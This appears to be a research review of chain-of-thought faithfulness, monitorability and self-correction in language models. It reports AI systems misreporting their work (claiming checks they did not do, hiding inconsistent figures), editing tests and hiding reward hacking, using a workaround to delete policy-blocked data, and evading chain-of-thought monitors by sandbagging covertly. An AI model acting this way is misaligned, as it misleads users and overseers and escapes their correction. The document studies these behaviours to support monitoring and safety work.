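A model's size had little to do with its score. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by almost 25 points. Young concludes that training methods and model family matter more than size. That may be right, but the 12 models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

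The scores also leave out how often cues change each model's answers. Cues changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers, and it failed to acknowledge the cue in about 32% of those cases. They changed only 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's answers, but it failed to acknowledge the cue in about 60% of those. Both models therefore made about 14 unacknowledged changes per 100 cued questions, although their faithfulness scores, 68.3% and 39.7%, would lead a reader to expect a large difference in hidden influence.

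The same model can acknowledge one cue far more often than another. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader cue in 96.4% of cases and the professor's opinion in 24.2%. Across all the models, the cue about an earlier answer had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%, but that figure is probably too low. The cue moved only about 11% of answers to the suggested option, and some of those would have moved anyway. Putting the suggested option first moved about 3% of answers, so chance probably accounts for at most 3%. If it accounted for the full 3%, and none of those chains mentioned the cue, the corrected rate would be about 50%, still the lowest.

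All these cues point to wrong answers, which may make models look more open than they usually are. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model may discuss a wrong hint because it treats it as a problem, but use a right one without comment. In the dose problem, it might mention a note that wrongly gives the dose as 660 mg, but copy 300 mg from a correct note and present the answer as the result of a calculation. The copied answer would do no immediate harm, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the model could work out doses.

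### What reaches the user

The four models with the highest faithfulness scores in the table are also among those that mention the cue least often in their answers. Their thinking usually mentioned it, but in at least 88% of cases the answer did not. GPT-OSS-120B is the most extreme example, with cue words in its thinking in 93% of the 819 cases where the cue swayed it, but in none of its answers. Qwen3.5-27B, which ranked seventh for faithfulness, used cue words in about 80% of its answers. A developer who reads the thinking would therefore disagree with a customer who sees only the answer about which model is more open.

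*Lie to Me* interprets the gap between thinking and answer as suppression, meaning that the models recognise the cue's influence but keep it out of their answers. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a model that replies with a letter and a line of justification has little room to discuss the cue. The keyword search may also exaggerate the gap, because it includes ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which are more likely to turn up by chance in thousands of words of thinking than in a short answer.

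But brevity and chance matches probably don't explain the whole gap, because its size depends on the cue. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models mentioned the professor's opinion in both the thinking and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but mentioned the unauthorised answer key only in the thinking in 62.7% of cases. The answers had the same format with both cues, and words such as "professor" and "unauthorized" rarely appear by chance. The difference may be because training discourages models from telling users about something improper but not from using it. Young proposes a hypothesis of this kind but did not test it.

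### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

Even a chain of thought that mentions every influence can give a false impression of when the model settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues (2026) looked for this with probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations. If a probe can read "300 mg" from the activations after the second sentence of a 20-sentence chain, and its reading never changes, the other 18 sentences probably didn't produce the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that Boppana and colleagues found that models often commit to an answer early and keep writing reasoning that is largely for show. It also cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that steps had less and less influence on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of the chain.

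When a model commits to an answer early, the reasoning that follows is not necessarily false. A pharmacist may know a dose at a glance and still do the conversion to check it. A model that does the same explains itself badly only if it presents the check as the way it found the answer. The check could also have changed the answer. However, the finding does undermine the assumption that a long chain of reasoning shows long deliberation.

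### What Anthropic found in Claude

Developers can look for hidden reasoning in places that outside researchers can't, such as training records. They publish some of what they find in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes an automated review of about one and a half million training episodes. The clearest problem was that the model gave confident answers that its thinking didn't support. Sometimes it told the user about checks that didn't appear in its thinking.

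In one episode, the model was given a visual puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. Its thinking was little more than a guess that the answer to this classic puzzle was usually B, but in its answer it claimed that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent where the faces met. In another episode, the model had to estimate the probability that some code would compile. It settled on 0.85 several times in its thinking, then answered 0.82 without explanation.

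A third case, which closely resembles a made-up dose calculation, came from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of the model. The model calculated a company's working capital as 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, which wasn't one of the options. It picked 3,600 as its guess at the answer key and decided to leave out the figure of 2,400 because that would expose the inconsistency. The user saw a calculation that appeared to give about 3,600. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

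In all three cases, somebody reading the thinking could have caught the problem. Reasoning that appears in neither the thinking nor the answer is harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) compares two ways of looking for it. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into short English descriptions. In about 5% of a sample of episodes, these descriptions suggested that the model was aware of a grader, including some episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

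The gap between 0.1% and 5% is less alarming than it looks, because the two figures measure different things and being aware of a grader is harmless in itself. The descriptions suggested that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in about 0.5% of the sample. That figure is fairer to compare with 0.1%, though it includes cases that Anthropic considers benign. Still, if the tool is roughly right, the model did not write down most of this reasoning.

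In an example from Anthropic, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its thinking, it planned to include both and point out the overlap. At the same moment, the tool's descriptions of its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. In a different task, the model used a workaround to delete data that a policy had blocked it from deleting. The descriptions suggested that it mistakenly believed the user had approved this.

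These examples are worrying, but we can't tell from them how common such reasoning is. Anthropic mostly looked at conversations its monitors had already flagged, and mostly at that early version. The descriptions also come from another trained model, which may add things the activations don't contain. The expense case is more convincing than most because what the model did fits the hidden reasoning better than it fits the written plan.

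Overall, Anthropic reports that Opus 5's thinking was unfaithful less often than Opus 4.8's but illegible more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also found an improvement. It started each model partway through a task in which the model had apparently begun to sabotage safety research, then checked whether its reasoning matched what it did next. The two differed in 1.6% of runs for Opus 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5, another recent Anthropic model.

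### GPT-6 Astra in ordinary tests

By contrast, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the chain of thought in OpenAI's latest flagship model compared with earlier models.

In the ordinary tests, Astra did a task without being asked to hide anything, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the monitor had to tell whether a planted change, such as a hint, had influenced the answer. In others, it had to identify which steps Astra had taken on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether Astra's output had a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and answers, or everything.

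In its basic form, the score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. The observer in the previous section's example, who caught 80 of 100 cheating runs and wrongly flagged 10 of 100 honest ones, would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An observer who flagged every run would catch all the cheating but score zero, because they would clear none of the honest runs.

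When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain lengths. Much of the overall decline occurred because Astra writes shorter chains, and more that are empty or nearly empty, which leaves the monitor with little evidence. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of the same length.

The gap didn't close on two tests. One was about destructive actions, and in the other Astra answered health questions after a patient had offered an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. The open models did the same when they named the professor and then claimed to have reached the same answer by their own analysis. A longer chain of thought doesn't help the monitor if the extra text is a better argument for an answer that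 came from something else, such as the patient's opinion.

In the same health test, however, Astra credited the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. Astra's reasoning was therefore less informative to the monitor but its answers were more informative, the reverse of the pattern for most of the open models. Astra scored higher than Sol overall when the monitor was given only actions and answers, although OpenAI attributes part of that difference to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. When the monitor was given everything, Astra generally scored lower.

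### GPT-6 Astra under adversarial testing

OpenAI also ran tests in which it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra was much better at this than Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only the chain of thought missed most of the cases it would have caught with Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing this covertly. In tests of sabotage, monitors that could also see the model's actions caught far more than those that read only its reasoning. In one test, learning that its chain of thought was being monitored led Astra to write less, although nobody had told it to hide anything.

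Astra can also control the form of its reasoning more closely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Testers asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In AISI's version of the test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Obeying such a rule is not deceptive, but Astra's greater control weakens a safeguard, because a model that can't control its chain of thought can't easily disguise it.

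OpenAI got one reassuring result when it tested whether Astra could hide its reasoning. It gave Astra mathematics problems that the model could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and asked it to work on them secretly while doing a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw the whole record always detected the secret work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning it needed inside text about something else.

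OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement that accompanied the release, notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade. It adds that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The strongest support for this comes from simulated office work, where OpenAI counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Astra caused one in 3.4% of runs and Sol in 18.8%. When the models had instructions on when to ask the user for permission, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%.

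Another comparison is harder to interpret. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these tasks by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chains contain less incriminating text. Some of the difference may therefore come from having less evidence to flag rather than from better conduct. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests to be substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is, because at one setting Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples.

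### Explanation or evidence?

Researchers disagree about how much the chain of thought reveals about a model's reasoning. In 2025, Barez and colleagues argued that it is not an explanation of how a model reached its answer. The same year, Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that it can be informative even when it is unfaithful, especially on tasks too hard to do without it.

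The evidence for the first claim is strong. When a model settles on 0.85 in its reasoning but answers 0.82, or calculates 3,300 but reports 3,600, the written reasoning hasn't determined the answer. The hint tests show that models regularly leave out a cause that the tester knows to be real, and Astra's health answers show the same in a newer and more capable model. A reader can't tell from a single chain of thought whether it has left out such a cause.

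There is also good evidence for METR's claim. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they could see only actions. Anthropic's reviewers read the text that was supposed to contain Opus 5's reasoning and learned from it that the model had guessed the answer to the cube puzzle. Astra failed to hide the mathematics it needed to write down, which fits the point about hard tasks particularly well.

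Both claims can be true, because reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Faithfulness matters most to someone who needs the real reasons for a decision, and monitorability to a company looking for signs of sabotage among thousands of runs.

METR's argument depends on models needing to write in order to think, and it is unclear how long that will remain true. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without any written reasoning, judging difficulty by how long people take. Sol solved problems that take people about 3.6 minutes half the time, and Astra had the same success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, models can now do many tasks without written reasoning that once required it.

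A hard problem also makes a model write out only some of its reasoning. The model may need to write out a long calculation, but it doesn't need to write down why it preferred one method, trusted one source or wanted one result. In the dose problem, it might have to show the conversion, but it wouldn't have to mention the professor's opinion that led it to look for an argument for 660 mg. That may be why Astra's longer chains made up for most of the lost evidence on some tests but much less of it on the health questions, which tested for an influence rather than a calculation.

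## Can reasoning be made faithful or checkable by design?

Developers can try to make a model's written steps the real cause of its answer, or they can ask for steps that someone else can check, whatever caused the answer. A system can achieve either without the other. For example, a model might copy the answer 300 mg from a note and then write out a correct conversion, which anyone can check but which the model didn't use. Nobody can check the step "adjust for the child's size in the usual way", even if the model really follows it.

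### Computing the answer from the steps

The surest way to make the steps matter is to compute the answer from them. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues did this in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In their method, usually called Faithful CoT, a language model translates the question into a program or another formal language, and ordinary software runs the result. For the dose problem, the model might write:

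```
weight_lb = 44
weight_kg = weight_lb / 2.2
dose_mg = weight_kg * 15
print(dose_mg)
```

The computer prints 300. If someone changes 44 to 66, it prints 450. The model never gives an answer itself, so the answer can come only from the computer. Lyu and colleagues report higher accuracy than with an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten sets of questions, so this arrangement needn't reduce accuracy.

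If the model overlooked the unit and wrote `weight_kg = 44`, the computer would print 660, and the program would be another faithful but invalid explanation.

But the program doesn't show why the model wrote those lines. The model may have divided by 2.2 because of the unit in the question, or because the same problem and program were in its training data. If the prompt mentioned that the last patient got 660 mg, the model might leave out the conversion to match, and the program wouldn't show that influence. Comments in the code can't establish the reason, because the computer ignores them. Faithful CoT therefore guarantees faithfulness only from the program to the answer, not from the question to the program.

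Entailer, the Allen Institute system that supports each answer with premises the model affirms, uses ordinary sentences instead of code. It works roughly like this:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A sparrow has feet."
2. The model proposes premises that would prove the statement, such as "A sparrow is a bird" and "Birds have feet."
3. The system asks the same model how confident it is in each premise, and how confident it is that the conclusion follows.
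4. It can look for further premises behind each premise, which produces a tree.
5. It compares the support for the rival answers and picks the strongest.

If the model assigns confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.9 to the two premises, and 0.95 to the step from them to the conclusion, the proof scores 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.81. In tests by Tafjord and colleagues, people judged that more than 70% of Entailer's arguments clearly showed how the answer followed. But the arguments don't show why the model assigns the premises high confidence, because the network produces those scores without reasons. The model also writes its premises to support a candidate answer it already has, even when that answer is false.

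### What rewarding correct answers does

Most reasoning models write free text before they answer, and developers reward them mainly for the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states that this kind of reinforcement learning lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy holds up. It takes the claim from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which does report those figures, but they support a narrower claim.

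Han and colleagues planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. A model passed on a question if its reasoning and answer agreed with and without the planted argument, and if the argument changed the position taken in either. They compared versions of two small model families, each with about 7 billion parameters:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
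| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The claim is based on drops of 13.7 and 10.5 points from the second row to the last row. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning lowered MiMo's score by only 0.6 points. Han and colleagues also say that current rewards score the format of the response as well as the correctness of the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

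Their definition of faithfulness may also penalize models for correcting mistakes. Suppose they plant an argument for 660 mg and the model quietly returns to its original answer of 300 mg. It fails because its answer contradicts the text before it. But under their formula, a model that openly rejects the argument before returning to 300 mg also fails, because the argument hasn't changed its answer. If reinforcement learning made the models better at recovering from mistakes, some of the fall in measured faithfulness would reflect that improvement.

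Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment, with more mixed results, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They measured the two aims separately. For causal importance, they cut the chain of thought at each token and measured how far the probability of the model's answer was from its final value. A model scores zero if its probability for 300 mg is already at the final value before it writes anything. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the chain and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The chain passed if the second model gave the same answer both times. "Convert the weight and multiply by the rate" would fail, because the second model couldn't work out the dose from it without the question.

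Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. The researchers suspected that the model could solve many of the puzzles without written reasoning, so they trained other copies to answer directly. On puzzles where both scores had ended up very low, the copies that reasoned were about five points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the rest, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

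Rewarding correct answers doesn't consistently make a model's reasoning less faithful, but it gives the model no incentive to use its written steps when it can answer without them. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar drift in models that answer questions about images, whose accuracy and faithfulness changed independently during training.

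### Training against decorative reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that affect the answer. To detect this, they removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time and o4-mini's 88% of the time. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes models use their steps. This is hard to reconcile with the claim they repeat from Han and colleagues.

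The evidence for that conclusion has serious problems. When o4-mini saw the review and only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its earlier answer 1.6% of the time, although random guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. Most likely, many replies were blank or unreadable and were counted as changed answers. If so, the 88% may not measure reasoning at all. Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained, and Basu and Chakraborty classed it as lacking this training partly because of how it behaved, which makes the comparison circular. Their two DeepSeek-R1 models are smaller models trained to imitate R1's written output, so they aren't clean examples of reinforcement learning.

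To make reasoning more faithful, Basu and Chakraborty propose deleting a random reasoning step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. A stricter version also sets a minimum for how much deletions must affect the answer. They tried both versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 arithmetic word problems. The average reward was −0.13 for the stricter version and −0.34 for training on correctness alone. But these averages are hard to compare because the methods trained on different signals, and Basu and Chakraborty didn't run their deletion test on the trained models.

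The only relevant figure in the paper is discouraging. The measure of how much deleting a step shifted the answer stayed at about 0.0000035, which is practically zero. Its lower limit was set at −0.05, but the measure can never be negative, so the limit couldn't have had any effect.

Rewarding a model for changing its answer whenever a reasoning step is deleted may also teach it to be fragile, because a model can redo a deleted step that it really used and still reach the same answer. A larger trial wouldn't remove this drawback.

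### Rewarding use of the steps

Yu and colleagues got better results with two simpler methods. In one, they showed Qwen2.5-3B worked explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning on eight kinds of puzzle where both scores had been close to zero. With 64 explanations per puzzle type, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Larger sets of explanations also raised accuracy, from about 30% to at least 50%. The explanations didn't include final answers, which suggests the model learned a way of working through the puzzles.

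In the other method, Yu and colleagues added one of the two scores to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either score generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they scored the chains again after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

Other researchers found faithfulness and correctness harder to combine. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that other models could follow to the same conclusion. When the reward also included correctness, the faithfulness reward rose more slowly than it did alone, and the correctness reward stopped improving. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes training that changes how information reaches the answer.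 This training did make shortcuts and cheating more visible in the chain of thought on arithmetic with hints and on code repair.

### Making the model list what it relies on

ReFIne, a training method from the University of California San Diego, teaches models to reason in a fixed layout. The model restates the problem, lists the facts it will use, makes a plan, works through the solution, answers, and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned three small Qwen3 models on about 8,000 examples in this layout. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right layout, references to earlier sections, and a confidence rating that matched the result.

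The ReFIne paper tested whether models disclosed a hint that attributed the correct answer to "an authoritative professor". It scored the cases where a model had been wrong without the hint and right with it. The ReFIne models mentioned the hint more often than models with ordinary training in all 12 combinations of model size and question set. The gap was widest for the 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where the ReFIne version mentioned the hint in 96% of scored cases and the ordinary version in 49%. For the 8-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science, the rates were closer, at 86% and 82%.

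Sun and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the list of facts. A model that lists every statement in the question will include the professor's opinion, but it could still claim to have found the answer independently, as some models in Young's study did.

The reward for references is even easier to satisfy. The model earns a third of it for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in its working. On competition problems, this reward taught the smallest model to name the sections without relying on them more. The share of its solutions that referred to the list of facts rose from 16% to 86%, but another model judged that the working stuck to the listed facts 99% of the time both before and after training.

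### Grading each step

The second aim, checkable reasoning, doesn't require knowing what went on inside the model. Suppose a model writes that 44 lb is 22 kg and that 22 × 15 = 300. Both statements are wrong, but the mistakes cancel out and the final answer is correct. A grader who sees only the answer gives full marks, while one who checks each step rejects the first line. Step grading also helps when the answer is wrong, because it locates the first mistake.

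A person, another model or a program that applies the rules of the subject can grade the reasoning. Developers can use the scores to choose among several solutions or as rewards in training. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards individual steps and compares the result with methods that reward only the outcome. On three sets of questions that require several facts, correctness rose by 1.6 points on average and hallucinations (made-up claims) fell by 4.7. These gains don't show that the model used the steps it wrote to reach its answers.

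When reasoning is graded step by step, the grader can miss a subtle mistake or be misled by confident wording. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean largely removes this weakness. The theorem and proof are written in a formal language, and a small program checks that every inference follows the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, whether a person, a language model or a random search produced the proof.

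Like s(CASP), a proof assistant can't detect a wrong translation of the question, so people have to compare the formal statement with the original. This comparison is often far less work than checking the proof. However, most everyday questions are hard to state formally.

### Handing the steps to someone else

Another test of checkable reasoning is whether someone can get the answer by following the steps without seeing the question. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) asks a model for steps that describe each operation but leave out the intermediate results and the answer. For the dose problem, they might read: "Take the weight, 44 lb. Divide by 2.2 to get kilograms. Multiply by 15 mg per kilogram." An executor then carries out the steps, with GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) interpreting them and tools doing operations such as arithmetic.

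Yang used 200 questions from each of six sets and four ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini for the steps. These are the averages:

| Questions | Original accuracy | Correct answers the executor also reached |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 93.2% | 98.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 75.6% | 95.4% |
| Code (CRUXEval) | 44.9% | 94.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 67.6% | 68.2% |
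| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 24.0% | 38.5% |

Results are good on arithmetic because the question supplies everything the solver needs. A HotpotQA question may depend on who directed a film and where that person was born, and an executor that can't look up the answer can't carry out the step "find the director's birthplace". The wording of the request also matters. On BBH, the executor recovered 96% of correct answers with one way of prompting and 46% with another.

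A pass shows that the steps were enough for this executor to reach the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used them. A model that copied 300 mg from a note could write the same three steps as one that had done the conversion, so Yu and colleagues needed a separate measure of causal importance.

Faithful steps can also fail, because Yang counts a success only when the executor reaches the correct answer.

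How much it matters whether reasoning is faithful or only checkable depends on what people want from it. A mathematician who has a valid proof may not care how the model found it. But someone whose job application a model has rejected has reason to care. The model might reject people with foreign names and then justify each decision with accurate remarks about gaps in their experience. Every remark could pass a check, and the applicant still wouldn't learn why the model had turned them down.

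### When the reward depends on how the reasoning looks

An obvious way to get readable, honest-looking reasoning is to have a grader read the chain of thought during training and reward good examples. But a model can earn this reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Baker and colleagues (2025) considered this problem in *CoT Monitoring* at OpenAI, where agents had found more complex and less detectable ways to cheat as the company scaled up reinforcement learning.

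Suppose a model gets one point when its program passes a set of tests, and loses one point if its reasoning mentions cheating. It can't solve the problem honestly, but it can edit the tests. Failing honestly scores zero, and so does cheating after writing "I'll just edit the tests." Cheating without mentioning it scores one. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so the model learns to cheat without leaving evidence in its reasoning.

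If the model could easily solve the problem, an honest solution would also earn a point, so the penalty might discourage some cheating. Developers can't count on this, because models are most likely to cheat on problems they can't solve.

This danger applies to step grading, ReFIne's reward for references and Yu and colleagues' reward for sufficiency, because all three depend on the wording of the chain. Yu and colleagues' reward for causal importance doesn't depend on the wording, but a model might earn it by becoming unsure of its answer whenever its reasoning is cut short. Success on the measure used in training is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and developers need to check for hidden influences with a test not used in the reward.

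OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct incentive to make the reasoning look good, but it also leaves the reasoning's quality largely uncontrolled. The same month, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so hiding the chain of thought from graders isn't enough to keep it informative.

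Companies have also broken this rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses cases in which graders saw the reasoning during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. It was harsher about Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos. The same error went unnoticed in the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller incident of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

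## Can a model repair its errors, alone or with feedback?

When a model revises its answers, it can repair wrong ones, but it can also spoil right ones. Whether revision pays off depends on how accurate the model was to begin with (*a*), the share of its wrong answers that it repairs (*f*) and the share of its right answers that it breaks (*b*). Its accuracy after revision is:

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

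Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 dose questions right. It then reviews all its answers, correcting 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. It gains four right answers and loses eight, which leaves 76. To keep its score from falling, it could spoil no more than 5% of its right answers. Revision lowers the score even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

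The margin narrows as models improve. If a model starts at 95% accuracy with the same repair rate, revising lowers its accuracy when it breaks more than about 1% of its right answers.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and describes work by Liu and Meng (2026), who applied them to repeated revision. If both rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards *f*/(*f* + *b*), regardless of where it started. The model above would go from 80% to 76%, then 73%, and eventually settle at 67%. In practice, the rates probably change from round to round, since errors that survive one review tend to be harder to fix.

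### Why early models did badly alone

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without new outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models asked to review their own reasoning often failed to improve their answers. Taking a majority vote among fresh answers could work better than revision for the same number of attempts.

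A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that models could improve an answer when they had reliable feedback on it. The likely bottleneck was producing that feedback, which models did badly. The survey also found that recognising an error was easier than avoiding it only for tasks where checking is exceptionally easy, though people often assume this is true in general.

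The breakage rate could also be very high. GPT-3.5 Turbo abandoned half of its right answers after Chua and colleagues asked "Are you sure?" At that rate, a model that starts at 80% accuracy can't finish above 60%, even if it repairs every mistake.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures three abilities needed to repair an error: noticing that an answer is wrong, finding where it went wrong, and producing a correct one. A model that overlooked the pounds in the dose problem might suspect that 660 mg is too much, but recheck only the multiplication and find nothing wrong. The paper also proposes an "error depth hypothesis" that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. If so, *f* falls as *a* rises, and both changes make revision less worthwhile.

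### What reinforcement learning changed

These early results came mostly from prompting models that hadn't been trained to revise. SCoRe, a method from Kumar and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to train a model over two attempts at the same problem. Rewarding only the final answer isn't enough to teach revision, because a model can earn the reward by getting the first attempt right and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus when the second attempt improves on the first (a repair, in the formula's terms) and a penalty when it makes things worse (breakage).

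During training, later reasoning models still earn the full reward for a right answer if they catch a mistake in their chain of thought along the way. They do much of their self-correction before they answer, so asking them to review the answer again adds less.

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow a direct comparison between how often models correct wrong answers and how often they change correct answers to wrong ones. In one test, models played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each model answered once and then revised its answer without outside feedback. The counts below assume 98 puzzles, the number that fits the reported percentages.

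| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 11 of 81 (14%) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 19 |
| o3-mini | 85 | 5 of 13 (38%) | 8 of 85 (9%) | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 25 of 83 (30%) | 63 |

GPT-4o, the only one of these that isn't a reasoning model, was the worst both at fixing wrong answers and at keeping right ones. It changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its score rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. o3-mini was far better at both, but its score fell. A gain in accuracy after revision is therefore a poor measure of how well a model corrects itself unless testers also report its initial accuracy.

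The breakage rates in this table may be too high. When Wan and colleagues had o3-mini check its work against a list of yes-or-no questions, its score on the same puzzles dropped from 87% to 0%. The scoring program probably couldn't read the revised answers, since a checklist wouldn't make a model unable to add and multiply. Some of the other answers counted as broken could have the same cause.

Wan and colleagues tried four existing ways of prompting a model to review its own answers on all five of their tasks, which also included sorting words, chess puzzles and competition mathematics. None raised the average accuracy of either reasoning model. Average accuracy fell from 73% to between 49% and 72% for o3-mini, and from 69% to between 45% and 63% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the method.

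The paper's own method did better, raising o3-mini to 78%, DeepSeek-R1 to 72% and GPT-4o from 34% to 51%. The model writes an abstract description of the task, including its quantities and rules, and uses that to solve the problem again instead of criticising its first answer. This is closer to a fresh attempt with a better prompt than to finding a mistake. The distinction hardly matters to somebody who wants right answers, but it matters for judging whether a model can recognise its own errors.

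### A more favourable benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Tie, Yuan and colleagues built CorrectBench to compare methods of self-correction, and used it to test 11 methods on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Some methods relied on the model alone, others let it consult outside sources such as a search engine, and a few involved extra training.

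The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy there from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests many first answers were blank, unreadable or in the wrong form. If so, part of the gain came from getting the models to give a usable answer at all.

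Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failures before trying again, showed how much outside information can matter. It raised accuracy on grade-school arithmetic by 3.4 points when it had the external tools it was designed to use, but lowered accuracy by 18.8 points without them.

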